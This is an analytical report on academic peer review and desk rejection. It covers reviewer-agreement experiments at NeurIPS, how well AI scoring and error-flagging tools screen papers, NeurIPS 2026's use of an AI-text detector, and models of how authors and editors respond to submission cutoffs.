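All the estimates for IJCAI and NeurIPS treat the reviewers' verdict as the truth, but two experiments at NeurIPS show that it is unreliable. In each, two independent committees reviewed the same tenth, approximately, of the submissions.

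*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which 166 papers completed both reviews. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with the 882 papers mentioned earlier. Both committees accepted 99, neither accepted 580, and they disagreed about 203. In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were not accepted by the other.

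A paper that one committee rejected after a full review in 2021 had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, nearly twice the 8% for IJCAI's early rejections. Some of the eight papers in Bessiere's audit may therefore have been bad papers accepted by luck.

Suppose, as in the running example, that reviewers accept a share h of truly good papers and a share f of bad ones. Then in any group of papers

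share truly good = (acceptance rate − f) / (h − f)

With h = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the 8% acceptance rate in the audit implies that about 6.7% of the rejected papers were good. Of the eight accepted papers, about three would be good and the rest would be bad papers accepted by chance, which fits Bessiere's reading of them rather well. Among the papers that passed the screen, 41% would be good. The screen would then have passed 87% of the good papers and 41% of the bad ones, which gives a separation of about 1.4 instead of 0.8.

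| h | f | Share truly good | Separation | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 0.78 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32% | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 25% | 1.37 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 21% | 1.86 | 13.4 |

Random errors by reviewers mix good and bad papers in both groups, so the groups look more alike than they are and the screen looks worse than it is. A small change in f matters a great deal here. If f were 8%, we would see an acceptance rate of 8% even if every rejected paper were bad.

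Duplicate reviews help to estimate h and f but can't determine them, because they provide only an acceptance rate and a rate of agreement, and there are three unknowns: h, f and the share of good papers. For NeurIPS 2021, h = 0.5 and f = 0.05 imply that 39% of the submissions were good and that about 88 papers would be accepted by both committees, close to the actual 99. But h = 0.7 and f = 0.1 fit slightly better, and imply that 21% were good. An editor has to estimate one of the three unknowns by judgement, and should try several values for it.

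If the journal uses review scores instead of verdicts, it can make a simpler correction by dividing the measured correlation between the desk score and the review score by the square root of the review score's reliability. Average scores from the two committees in 2014 correlated at 0.55. With that as the reliability, a measured correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40/√0.55, or 0.54. If 20% of papers are good, this raises the separation from about 0.7 to 1.0.

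The reliability has to be estimated by comparing scores from separate committees, since reviewers of the same paper influence one another. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into a part common to all of the paper's reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general harshness and a part for personal opinion. With harshness excluded, the common part and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variance. If the common part reflected only the paper's quality, the average scores from two committees of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75, but they found a correlation of 0.55. Discussion within each committee could explain the difference.

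Reviewers' errors can also make a screen look more accurate than it is. If editors and reviewers both favour long reference lists (Cortes and Lawrence's example of consistent but wrong decisions), their shared mistake will count as accuracy in the audit. Duplicate reviews and larger samples don't reveal this problem.

NeurIPS's experience suggests that a journal would add noise by counting only outstanding papers as good. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

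The NeurIPS experiment also shows why the people in an audit shouldn't know which papers are being audited. The committees didn't know which papers had duplicates, but the authors did, and for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher score. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that an editor has already rejected a paper may find it hard to judge it afresh.

### The procedure

1. Score every submission before deciding on it, and keep the scores along with the name of the editor.
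2. Send a random sample of rejected papers to full review, with more from near the cutoff. Use a different editor and don't tell the reviewers. Aim for about 400 papers over several years.
3. Scale up the results to all rejected papers, weighting each audited paper by the number it stands for, and add the papers that passed. This gives the share of good papers, H and F.
4. Have two separate sets of reviewers judge some papers, and correct the estimates for a few plausible values of h and f.
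5. Calculate d = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) and the implied cost ratio, and repeat the calculation at both ends of the sampling interval.
6. Compare the implied ratio with the costs the journal would choose deliberately, and the acceptance rate just above the cutoff with the rate those costs imply. Move the cutoff only if the difference is too large to be chance.

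## Using AI scores as the screening signal

The theory doesn't require the signal to come from a person, and a language model can score every submission within minutes at little cost. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers at under $1 apiece. The editor still needs to know how well the scores separate good papers from bad ones, where the cutoff falls on the tool's scale, and whether the tool makes the same mistakes as other readers.

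### A test on 300 conference papers

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tested AIPR, a commercial tool that scores manuscripts out of 100. Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, and so benefits from a good result, but registered the hypotheses publicly before comparing any score with a decision, and released the data. The sample was 300 submissions to ICLR 2026: 150 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 50 accepted as talks. When AIPR used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, its scores separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.82, and the two groups' mean scores were 1.28 standard deviations apart.

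Those two figures agree under the normal model, since Φ(1.28/√2) = 0.82. The straight-line check described earlier also holds fairly well. Its slope is about 1.1, so the scores of rejected papers vary only slightly more than those of accepted ones.

ICLR accepts 27.4% of papers, not half, so the last column of the table reweights the sample to that rate.

| AIPR score | Papers in the sample | Share rejected in the sample | Chance of acceptance if 27.4% are good |
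|---|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 59 | 90% | 4% |
| 64–66 | 52 | 77% | 10% |
| 67–69 | 56 | 45% | 32% |
| 70–71 | 49 | 35% | 42% |
| 72–81 | 84 | 18% | 63% |

With the running example's costs of 6 and 1, the break-even probability is again 1/7, or about 14%. After the same reweighting, papers scoring exactly 65 had about a 9% chance of acceptance and papers scoring 66 had about 17%, so the cutoff belongs between those scores. Both estimates are rough because fewer than 20 papers had each score. Rejecting everything at 65 or below would remove 42% of all submissions and 8% of the good ones.

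The normal model gives nearly the same answer. The next table compares it with the separation of 0.78 estimated for IJCAI's human screeners, assuming in both cases that 27.4% of papers are good.

| Signal | Submissions rejected | Good papers rejected | Loss per submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pass everything) | 0% | 0% | 0.73 |
| d = 0.78 | 21% | 7.5% | 0.66 |
| d = 1.28 | 39% | 10% | 0.53 |

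The better signal rejects more good papers, which can happen when the editor leans towards passing submissions, but it also keeps far more bad papers from reaching reviewers. It saves about 0.14 per submission, equivalent to roughly a sixth of a review.

This doesn't show that the tool beats people. The small IJCAI audit left a range of 0.35 to 1.2, which overlaps the range of about 1.1 to 1.6 that the interval for AIPR's AUC implies. IJCAI's screeners also had only a few minutes per paper.

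The measured separation also depends on the mix of papers. Georgantas left out 5,188 withdrawn and 908 desk-rejected submissions, together 31% of the total. Many of these were probably easy to recognise as weak, so including them might have raised the separation. Talks were over-represented, which raised it, but dropping them lowers the AUC recalculated from the score bands by only about 0.01.

"Good" also means something different at each venue, because it depends on that venue's reviewers. Correcting for reviewers' random errors could nearly double the IJCAI figure. Boos cites an estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full, so part of the agreement at ICLR may be between language models. A journal that wants to compare a tool with its editors should have both score the same submissions, and it should audit the rejections.

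### A short prompt did almost as well

AIPR gives the model about 2,200 words of instructions, then has it check its own criticisms in a second pass. Georgantas compared this with a one-paragraph prompt asking the model to rate the paper's quality from 0 to 100. On 100 of the papers, using the larger GPT-5.4, AIPR had an AUC of 0.87 and the short prompt had 0.80. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.16, so the test didn't establish that AIPR was better.

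It couldn't establish that the two were equal either, and a real gap would matter. With the costs above, the loss per submission is about 0.44 at an AUC of 0.87 and 0.55 at an AUC of 0.80, a difference of about 115 units over 1,000 submissions.

Georgantas puts more weight on repeatability. In a trial with ten papers, AIPR's score typically varied by 0.7 points when the same paper went through the system again, and the short prompt's by 2.8. A repeatable score can still be wrong, though authors have good reason to want a tool that gives the same answer twice. The AUCs already include this random variation, because each came from single readings. The variation is also easy to reduce. AIPR used nearly eight times as much text per paper as the short prompt, so for the same amount of processing a journal could run the prompt seven times and average the scores, which would reduce the variation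 from 2.8 points to about 1.1.

Neither method provides a ready-made cutoff. Georgantas preregistered a trial cutoff of 60, but almost every paper scored above it, so AIPR's accept-or-reject predictions were barely better than chance. The lowest-scoring fifth of papers scored up to 63 with the small model and up to 70 with the large one. An editor who set a cutoff of 65 for the small model and then switched to the large one would reject hardly any papers. Each new version therefore needs its own cutoff, as with the mammography software.

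Georgantas doesn't recommend automatic rejection. A low score is meant to prompt a closer look by a person, and a high score shouldn't exempt a paper from review. The tool gave 77 points to a paper that reviewers turned down partly because they considered it an arguably trivial combination of existing methods. The tool has trouble detecting a dull idea in a well-written paper, and it can't run an experiment or check a proof by redoing it.

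### Why several models may amount to one

Pooling scores from three models instead of using one helps only as far as the models' errors differ. In AIPR, the scores from the small and large models had a correlation of 0.81. After allowing for the papers' real quality, with half the sample good and separations of 1.28 and 1.46, the correlation between the two models' errors is about 0.72.

At that level of error correlation, averaging three models that each have a separation of 1.28 raises the separation only to 1.42, and adding more models could not raise it above 1.51. These two models came from one company and followed the same instructions. Models from different companies might share fewer errors, as the score correlation of 0.49 between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests.

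Boos proposes a rule of this kind for a health sciences journal. Three models, running on the journal's own computers to protect confidentiality, would each score a paper from 1 to 5 on methods, statistics, clarity and citations. If at least two scored it below 3.5 on the same criterion, the paper would go back to the author without a person seeing it. This would apply only to authors who had agreed in advance. Everyone else's papers could be returned for revision, but the models couldn't issue a final rejection.

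Requiring two votes guards against errors by a single model. Suppose that each model wrongly marks down 10% of good papers on a given criterion. If their errors were independent, at least two models would mark down the same good paper 2.8% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.72, the figure is about 8%, so the second vote removes little of the risk. A paper must also pass all four criteria, and between 8% and 29% of good papers would fail at least one, depending on how closely the criteria are related.

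Nobody has tested the rule. Boos acknowledges that the models may share blind spots, such as undervaluing new methods. Models small enough to run locally may also assess manuscripts poorly. Boos cites a study in which five open models sorted 200 transplantation manuscripts by journal quality quartile, and the best model chose the correct quartile 35% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time if the quartiles were equally common.

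A person's errors are more likely to differ from a model's. If an editor with a separation of 0.78 and a tool with a separation of 1.28 make unrelated errors, the best weighted combination of their scores has a separation of 1.50. If their errors correlate at 0.3, the combined separation is 1.35. At a correlation of about 0.61, the editor's score adds nothing to the tool's.

This advantage depends on the editor reading the paper before seeing the score. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, model a journal that shows the same AI review to all its human reviewers. Each reviewer's estimate of quality then becomes a weighted average of their own impression and the AI's. If the weight on the AI is ω, the variance of the panel's error is

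ω²A + (1 − ω)²B

where A is the variance of the AI's error and B is that of the human panel's average. Adding reviewers reduces B but leaves the first term alone, so the AI's mistake sets a floor that more reviewers can't lower. The best weight is B/(A + B), which is always above zero and below one.

In one example, the AI's error variance, A, is 2, and two reviewers without AI would have an error variance of about 0.60. Giving the AI a weight of 0.23 reduces this to 0.46, even though the AI is much less accurate than the reviewers. A weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.65, which is worse than ignoring the AI. The model assumes that the AI is unbiased, and a systematic bias would add to the error from relying on it heavily.

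### Flags for particular errors

Many tools list specific errors instead of giving an overall score. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve AI reviewers on them. They also ran the reviewers on unaltered copies to see how often the tools raised false alarms. One of the twelve, Skepthical, is the research team's own.

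The share of errors found varied widely between models. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, while Skepthical found 71% and 77%. Two small open models trained on past reviews found almost none.

Most systems had false-flag rates below 10%. The main exceptions, apart from the two small open models, were the single models with detailed instructions, whose rates on machine learning papers ran from 11.5% to 22.7%. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues. (Skepthical's own mathematics module did the checking for these, so some of the supposed false alarms may be the module's mistakes.)

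A false-flag rate of 10% means that 10% of the tool's flags are false, not that it wrongly flags 10% of good papers. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven each, and the adjudicators judged only 2.8% of the flags clearly false. So ordinary papers contain many genuine or at least arguable faults, and rejecting every paper with a flag would reject nearly all of them.

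An editor can use such a tool by checking the one or two flags that would justify rejecting the paper if they were correct. This check takes minutes and is essential for mathematics. The audit doesn't cover whether a paper is new or important, which is often what the editor most needs to judge.

### Checkable traits and quality

Some developers want AI to go beyond catching errors and check for signs of rigour, such as whether authors registered their analysis in advance or whether a result holds when the method changes. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) objects to using these signs as measures of quality. Hullman accepts integrity filtering, which looks for basic failures such as plagiarism, fake citations or results that the authors' own code can't reproduce. A paper that fails such a test has a serious problem, though passing doesn't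 make it good. Epistemic filtering, which ranks or rejects papers by supposed signs of scientific value, needs a further argument that the signs track value.

Replication and preregistration are often only loosely related to a paper's quality. A false result can replicate reliably if every repetition contains the same measurement error, and a real effect can fail to replicate in a small study. Requiring registered plans also penalises exploratory work, where the researcher couldn't have known in advance what to test.

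The running example shows that a perfectly detectable trait can be useless for screening. Suppose that 60% of good papers and 40% of bad ones have a registered plan, and that a tool identifies these plans without error. Rejecting all papers without a plan would remove 480 bad papers, saving 480 units, and 80 good ones, losing 6 × 80 = 480 units. The rule would gain nothing, and it would do harm if good and bad papers differed any less in how often they have a plan.

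Hullman asks developers to state what hidden quality a signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it should change, and under what assumptions it would improve that decision. In an example using psychology studies, statistical significance and successful replication both helped in judging whether an effect was large relative to the noise, but neither improved decisions about whether its reported direction was right. So a separation measured for one purpose may not hold for another. Hullman also expects authors to put effort into whatever the tools reward.

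Keeping a person in charge doesn't fully answer the objection, since editors tend to rely on whatever a tool shows them. The objection applies less to AIPR's overall score than to a checklist, because Georgantas compared the score with reviewers' decisions, but the score is still a prediction of what those reviewers would say.

### Rejecting papers for AI-written text

The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, applied a cutoff to a measure of AI-written text. The track's rules required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. The chairs ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram divides a paper into windows of text and classifies each one, and the paper's score is the share of windows it flags. For this screen, a "good" paper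 is one that followed the rule, whatever its quality.

| Pangram score | Other evidence required | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | None | Rejected, normally without appeal | 77 |
| At least 0.8 | Author with several solo papers, or with another desk rejection | Rejected, normally without appeal | 79 |
| At least 0.5 | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Rejected, normally without appeal | 22 |
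| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | Rejected unless authors proved compliance | 123 |

The first three rows add up to 178 rejections, or 18.4% of submissions. The year before, the same track desk-rejected 140 of 657 papers, or 21%, for other reasons (NeurIPS, 2025).

The appeal zone resembles the middle range in Pauker and Kassirer's medical problem, where it is worth getting more evidence before deciding. Here the authors had to supply that evidence with a version history showing that they had developed the content before using AI and had checked the result afterwards.

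Higher prior odds can justify the lower cutoff of 0.8. Suppose the chairs would reject a paper only if they were 99% sure that it broke the rule. If 30% of all papers break it, the score must be 231 times as likely for a rule-breaker as for a compliant author. If other evidence has already raised the probability to 80%, the score need only be 25 times as likely, so a lower score is enough. But an author's second high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a compliant author whose style triggers the detector will trigger it in every paper.

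The 0.5 cutoff fits this reading less well. A declaration that no AI was used removes the innocent explanation that permitted copy-editing produced the score. But the declaration alone hardly makes a violation more likely, because honest authors who wrote everything themselves would make it too.

A cutoff of 0.9 also means little without the definition of the score. With Pangram's usual windows of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored at least 0.9. The chairs worried that a little AI text could condemn a whole window, so they switched to windows of about 100 words, and the share fell to 12.7%. (The appeal zone also held 12.7% of submissions, by coincidence. Some papers above 0.9 presumably met the conditions in the second or third row of the table, which would explain why the first row has only 77.)

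With smaller windows, the detector also missed more AI-written papers. Among ten papers the chairs generated with ChatGPT, the share scoring at least 0.9 fell from 100% to 70%. If all the submissions flagged at first had been like those ten, about 30% of submissions would still have scored above 0.9. Only 12.7% did, so most of the papers that dropped out were probably mixtures of human and AI writing.

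### False accusations in the population that matters

Ronacher (2026) reports in *Interpreting Pangram* that Pangram claims a false positive rate of only 0.0041% on human text, and that people who write with a model's help often see their posts labelled entirely AI. The NeurIPS chairs relied on audits that put the false positive rate below 0.1%, and on their own check of 159 papers from a 2022 conference with a similar style, none of which scored 0.5 or higher. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%, or 18 papers in a pool of 969.

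Critics object more to the choice of 2022 papers as the population. Those papers predate ChatGPT, so their authors couldn't have used it even for permitted editing, whereas many honest authors in 2026 did. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts they sampled from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. The recent rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. When they asked a model to improve the prose of human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of the recent ones.

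Neither result gives the false-accusation rate at NeurIPS, because some of the recent abstracts may contain AI text and the request to the model went beyond correcting grammar. The chairs tested their rule more directly by having GPT-5.5 edit passages from ten papers in permitted ways, and Pangram flagged none of the edited passages. But with only ten passages for each kind of editing, a true rate of 26% would still produce no flags about 5% of the time.

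The number of wrongful rejections depends heavily on this unknown rate. If the cutoffs flagged 0.1% of compliant papers, at most one of the 178 rejections would be wrong. At 1% it would be up to 10, and at 5% up to 48, more than a quarter of the total. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* summarises a complaint from one rejected author, who ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores from 24% to 69%. None reaches 0.8, but if the windows were the same size, the highest would exceed the 0.5 cutoff for an author who had declared no AI use.

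The chairs gave three reasons for accepting some risk of error. AI text can read smoothly while departing from what its authors meant, so reviewers have to check it. Careful and careless users often produce text that looks the same, and the chairs thought the research community should not have to do the work of telling them apart. They also thought AI drafting offers little benefit in a paper whose purpose is to argue. In their view, an author who let AI write the paper and then verified every line had still broken the rule. Many critics would call rejecting that paper an error, so the two sides would disagree about the error rate even if the detector were perfect.

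The screen also doesn't show that the rejected papers were bad. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) makes quality the ground for rejection. Munger, a journal editor, had recently received three largely AI-written manuscripts to review, and the journals declined to act on the missing or incomplete disclosures. To use AI-written text as a sign of low quality, an editor would need to know how much worse such papers are on average. The NeurIPS chairs could have found out by sending a random sample of the 178 to review.

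## How authors and editors respond to the cutoff

So far we have treated the pool of submissions as fixed. In practice, authors decide where to send a paper partly by guessing whether it will get past the desk, so changing the cutoff also changes the pool. Editors may also have reasons to reject more or fewer papers than they would by following the formulas.

### When an author submits

Suppose that an author knows the quality q of a paper exactly. Submitting costs s, which includes formatting, fees and the delay if the editor rejects the paper. Getting past the desk is worth v to the author. The editor sees q plus normal noise with standard deviation σ and passes papers that score above t, so this paper passes with probability Φ((q − t)/σ). The author submits when vΦ((q − t)/σ) is more than s, which means when

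q > t + σΦ⁻¹(s/v)

The weakest paper anyone submits therefore has a chance of s/v of passing, whatever the cutoff. If the editor raises the cutoff by one point, the quality of the weakest submission also rises by one point, because authors whose chances have fallen below s/v no longer submit.

The effect of noise depends on whether s is more or less than half of v. The table gives the quality of the weakest paper submitted when the cutoff is 60.

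| Cost as a share of the prize, s/v | σ = 5 | σ = 10 | σ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.6 | 47.2 | 40.8 |
| 30% | 57.4 | 54.8 | 52.1 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 70% | 62.6 | 65.2 | 67.9 |

When the burden of submitting, s, is less than half the prize, v, Φ⁻¹(s/v) is negative and authors submit weaker papers as noise increases, because even a small chance of success is worth trying for and noise raises that chance. If quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, tripling the noise in the top row raises the share of authors who submit from 36% to 82%. When s is more than half of v, authors need better than even odds, and with more noise only those with the strongest papers submit. Most journals are probably in the upper rows, because submitting takes little from the author except time.

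Suppose bad papers become easy to produce in the two-class model. Keep the 200 good papers of the running example, with d = 1 and costs of 6 and 1, but let people write bad papers as long as they expect to gain from it. Let s now include the cost of writing the paper. If more than a share s/v of bad papers passed, more people would write them, and the editor would respond with a stricter cutoff. Submissions and the cutoff stop changing when exactly a share s/v of bad papers passes.

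| s/v for a bad paper | Bad papers submitted | Best cutoff c* | Good papers rejected | Bad papers sent to review | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 565 | −0.75 | 21 | 339 | 465 |
| 46% (running example) | 800 | −0.41 | 37 | 370 | 589 |
| 30% | 1,230 | +0.02 | 63 | 369 | 750 |
| 20% | 1,689 | +0.34 | 87 | 338 | 862 |
| 10% | 2,622 | +0.78 | 122 | 262 | 995 |

As bad papers become easier to produce, the number of papers reaching reviewers barely changes at first and then falls. Most of the harm is to authors who submit good papers. In the last row of the table, editors desk-reject 122 of their 200 papers. A journal that looked only at its reviewers' workload would miss this loss.

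An editor who could commit to a cutoff in advance would do much better. In the 30% row, a cutoff very slightly above +0.02 would give bad papers a negative expected payoff, so nobody would submit them, and the loss would fall from 750 to about 381. But the editor would have to keep rejecting 63 of the 200 papers while knowing that all 200 were good, because people would submit bad papers again if the editor stopped.

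### Authors who try again

Rejected authors can also resubmit. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models a prestigious conference that announces an acceptance threshold and authors who choose whether to submit there first or go straight to a venue that accepts everything. The model concerns acceptance after review, but the submitting authors' reasoning also applies to desk rejection.

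Say a paper at the prestigious conference is worth w times as much as one at the fallback venue, and each round of delay multiplies its value by η. A rejection costs the author 1 − η in delay, and an acceptance gains w − η compared with falling back a round later. The author therefore submits when the chance of acceptance exceeds

(1 − η) / (w − η)

which plays the part of s/v. If w is 3 and each round of delay costs 20% of a paper's value, the figure is 9%. With one review per paper and normal noise, the weakest paper submitted is then 1.34σ below the conference's threshold.

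Authors in the basic model know their papers' quality, so they learn nothing from a rejection and resubmit until they succeed. The conference therefore eventually accepts every paper submitted, even though it rejects many in any one round. Its real standard is the quality of the weakest paper submitted. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between that quality and the announced threshold the resubmission gap, and it doesn't depend on the threshold or on how quality is distributed. On the 100-point scale with σ = 10, a conference that wanted to accept no paper below 58.4 would have to announce a threshold of about 72.

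The papers just above the real standard take up most of the reviewing. With the same numbers, a paper at 58.4 needs 11 submissions on average, and a paper at 72 needs two. A conference can therefore save a lot of reviewing by placing its standard where few papers lie just above it. In simulations, asking for more than three reviews per paper rarely helped, but better reviews often did.

Fast desk rejection is good for authors, but in this model it also gives them less reason to screen their own work. If an answer comes so quickly that a round loses them only 2% of a paper's value, authors will submit with a 1% chance of success, and the gap grows from 1.34σ to 2.33σ. A journal usually won't consider the same paper twice, but the "conference" can stand for several equivalent venues that authors try in turn.

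All this depends heavily on authors knowing how good their papers are. When Zhang and colleagues simulated authors who were unsure and learned from reviews, the trade-off between conference quality and reviewing effort was clearly worse, because authors were worse at deciding whether to submit.

### Journals that share reviewers

*Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) models authors who have only a rough idea of their paper's quality. An elite journal publishes a fixed share of all papers, and an author submits if the prize times the chance of acceptance covers the cost of submitting. In this model, noisier review always attracts more submissions, even when submitting costs more than half the prize. This differs from the rule above because the journal has to publish its fixed share. If noise deterred authors, the journal would have to lower its bar until enough of them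 submitted.

That creates a feedback loop. When submissions increase, editors have to use less suitable reviewers or overwork the good ones. Reviews then become less accurate, which encourages authors to submit more papers that have little chance of acceptance.

Desk rejection can weaken the loop. Bergstrom and Gross add an editor who sees a noisy signal of quality and picks the desk cutoff that gives the best published papers. In the cases they computed, with one journal publishing 20% of papers, readers got better papers, reviewers had fewer to read, and authors wasted less effort on failed submissions. The gains were smaller when the editor's signal was noisier.

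With several journals, each has a reason to reject too little at the desk. A journal that asks for a review gets the whole benefit, but the tired reviewer is a loss to every journal. The appendix to the paper makes this precise. Rank the reviewers from best to worst, and let v(L) be the value of a report from the last reviewer used when a share L of all manuscripts goes to review, and v̄(L) the average value of all the reports. A single journal stops when v(L) = 0. With J journals drawing at random from the same pool, the total settles where

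v(L) + (J − 1)v̄(L) = 0

As J grows, the average report becomes worth no more than a desk rejection. Suppose the value of a report falls linearly and reaches zero when 40% of manuscripts have gone to review.

| Journals sharing the pool | Manuscripts sent to review | Total value of reviewing, compared with one journal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 89% |
| 5 | 67% | 56% |
| 10 | 73% | 33% |
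| Very many | 80% | 0% |

This is the same problem as leaving reviewers' time out of the review cost r, which earlier lowered the break-even probability from 14% to 6%. The appendix model leaves out how authors respond, and its editors can't tell one manuscript from another before review, so it is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The result also depends on reviewers being scarce. If journals could easily find new reviewers of equal quality, as Moreno suspects some could, one journal's use of a reviewer would take little from the other journals.

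### Editors who want to look able

An editor's concern for reputation can have the opposite effect if authors notice whether an editor decides alone or asks for reviews, and think better of editors who don't need help.

To see how this works, let the editor choose between rejecting a paper, accepting it outright and sending it to review. Reviewers always get it right and cost 1, and a good paper is worth 7 once published, so C_A is 1 and C_R is 6 as before. Accepting a bad paper without review does harm M. The editor's own reading is either favourable or unfavourable, and is right with probability a. After an unfavourable reading, an editor who cares only about the journal should

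- reject if π is below aC_A / (aC_A + (1 − a)C_R)
- accept without review if π is above a(M − C_A) / (a(M − C_A) + (1 − a)C_A)
- send the paper to review if π is in between.

After a favourable reading, a and 1 − a swap places in both formulas. The formulas are the two medical thresholds from earlier, written in terms of the share of good papers before the editor reads anything.

If half of a journal's submissions are good, an able editor who is right 80% of the time and a less able one who is right 60% of the time should both ask for reviews after an unfavourable reading. The able editor should reject at once only if fewer than 40% of submissions are good, and the less able one only if fewer than 20% are. Rejecting at once would leave the journal worse off by an average of 0.4 units with the able editor and 1.8 with the less able one. With M = 10, accepting outright after a favourable reading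 would leave it worse off by 1.0 and 3.0 units, respectively.

If looking able is worth 1.5 units per paper, the able editor will decide every paper alone and the less able one will send every paper to review. Authors will then be right to take a quick decision as a sign of ability. The less able editor could also decide quickly, but would lose more from the extra mistakes than they would gain from looking able.

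This display of ability hurts the journal. The able editor is wrong about one paper in five, so the journal loses an average of 0.2 × (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.7 per paper, compared with 1 if every paper is reviewed. It would be better off with the less able editor unless the able one were right more than about 88% of the time. Journals rarely accept papers unreviewed, so the loss that matters in practice is the 0.4 on each paper that deserved a review and didn't get one.

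The strength of this motive depends on what authors infer from a quick rejection. Many see it as a sign that the editor was busy or careless, and an editor who expects that reaction gains no reputation by skipping review. A shared pool of reviewers makes journals desk-reject too few papers, while concern for reputation may make able editors desk-reject too many. Which effect is larger probably varies by journal.

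### Papers written to pass

Authors can also change the paper, or at least how it looks. Bertola (2024), in *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments*, studies people who choose how much effort to put in before a noisy test, and suggests editorial decisions as one application. Some people aim above the threshold and worry about bad luck, while others aim below it and hope for good luck. Raising the threshold slightly makes the first group work harder, because more of them are at risk, and the second group work less, because success is less likely. If the threshold rises too far, people in the first group start aiming below it too. In a standard exam that about half the candidates passed, Bertola finds the expected dip in results around the pass mark.

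So a stricter cutoff may improve the papers of authors who were already close to good enough and make other authors' papers sloppier. Authors who do put in more effort may spend it on polish rather than real improvements.

If polishing adds the same number of points to every paper, the editor can raise the cutoff by that number. The same papers pass, and the authors have wasted their time. It's worse if bad papers gain more than good ones. On the 100-point scale used earlier, suppose polishing lifts the average bad paper from 50 to 53 and leaves good papers at 60. The separation falls from 1 to 0.7, and the smallest loss on 1,000 papers rises from 589 to 684. The editor can't reduce that loss by adjusting the cutoff, because 684 is already the loss at the best cutoff, which hardly moves, from 50.9 to 50.7.

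Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, consider authors who divide their effort between substance and presentation. They find that review encourages substantive work only if reviewers' reward for presentation, relative to substance, stays below a certain level. That level falls as presentation becomes easier to produce, holding competition for research resources fixed, so a review process that once did no harm can start to do harm even if reviewers behave as before. Committing to ignore presentation therefore becomes more valuable, although it also discards some information about quality.

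They also distinguish two kinds of paper that this report has so far grouped together as "bad": flawed papers, which validity checks can catch, and valid but trivial papers, which pass any such check. Even flaws can be hard to detect from the text alone. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment with autonomous AI research agents in which referees who saw only the text objected to 11 of the 16 flawed drafts and 10 of the 16 drafts whose flaws had been corrected. That is a separation of about 0.17, which would make the signal almost useless in the running example, though 32 drafts are far too few for a firm estimate.

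### Loosen the standard, or reject papers unread?

Two 2026 papers model how journals should respond to pressure from AI, and their advice at first seems to conflict. In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, Hakobyan (2026) finds that journals should first tighten their acceptance standard and later loosen it. Fourie (2026) finds that when good work is scarce, a journal protects the value of its approval by rejecting the papers it can't read.

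In Hakobyan's model, authors use AI to polish papers, and reviewers can use it to write reports without reading the papers. As long as AI reports are unconvincing, only conscientious reviewers accept invitations, and they do the work. In that case, the editor should accept fewer papers than the starting rate of 30%. This moves the bar further out in the tail, where fewer papers lie close to it, so polish changes fewer decisions and authors put less effort into it.

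Once AI reports are good enough, every invited reviewer accepts, and in the baseline case the share who do real work drops from 100% to 12.5%. Polish then matters less because few reviewers look at the paper. The editor should start detecting and discarding AI reports, but this gives the remaining reviews more weight, so authors compete on polish again. The editor accepts more than 30% of papers to keep authors from ending up worse off.

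The loosening depends on that last step. For any given quality of review, accepting more papers lowers the average quality of what the journal publishes, so an editor with no obligation to authors would never loosen the standard. Hakobyan defends the obligation by arguing that reforms that hurt authors won't last when authors can submit elsewhere. The reversal also requires reviewers' effort to fall sharply. It can still occur if AI improves the research itself, as long as authors also use AI for polish. The number of authors is fixed, so a looser standard can't attract weaker papers the way it does under the submission rule above.

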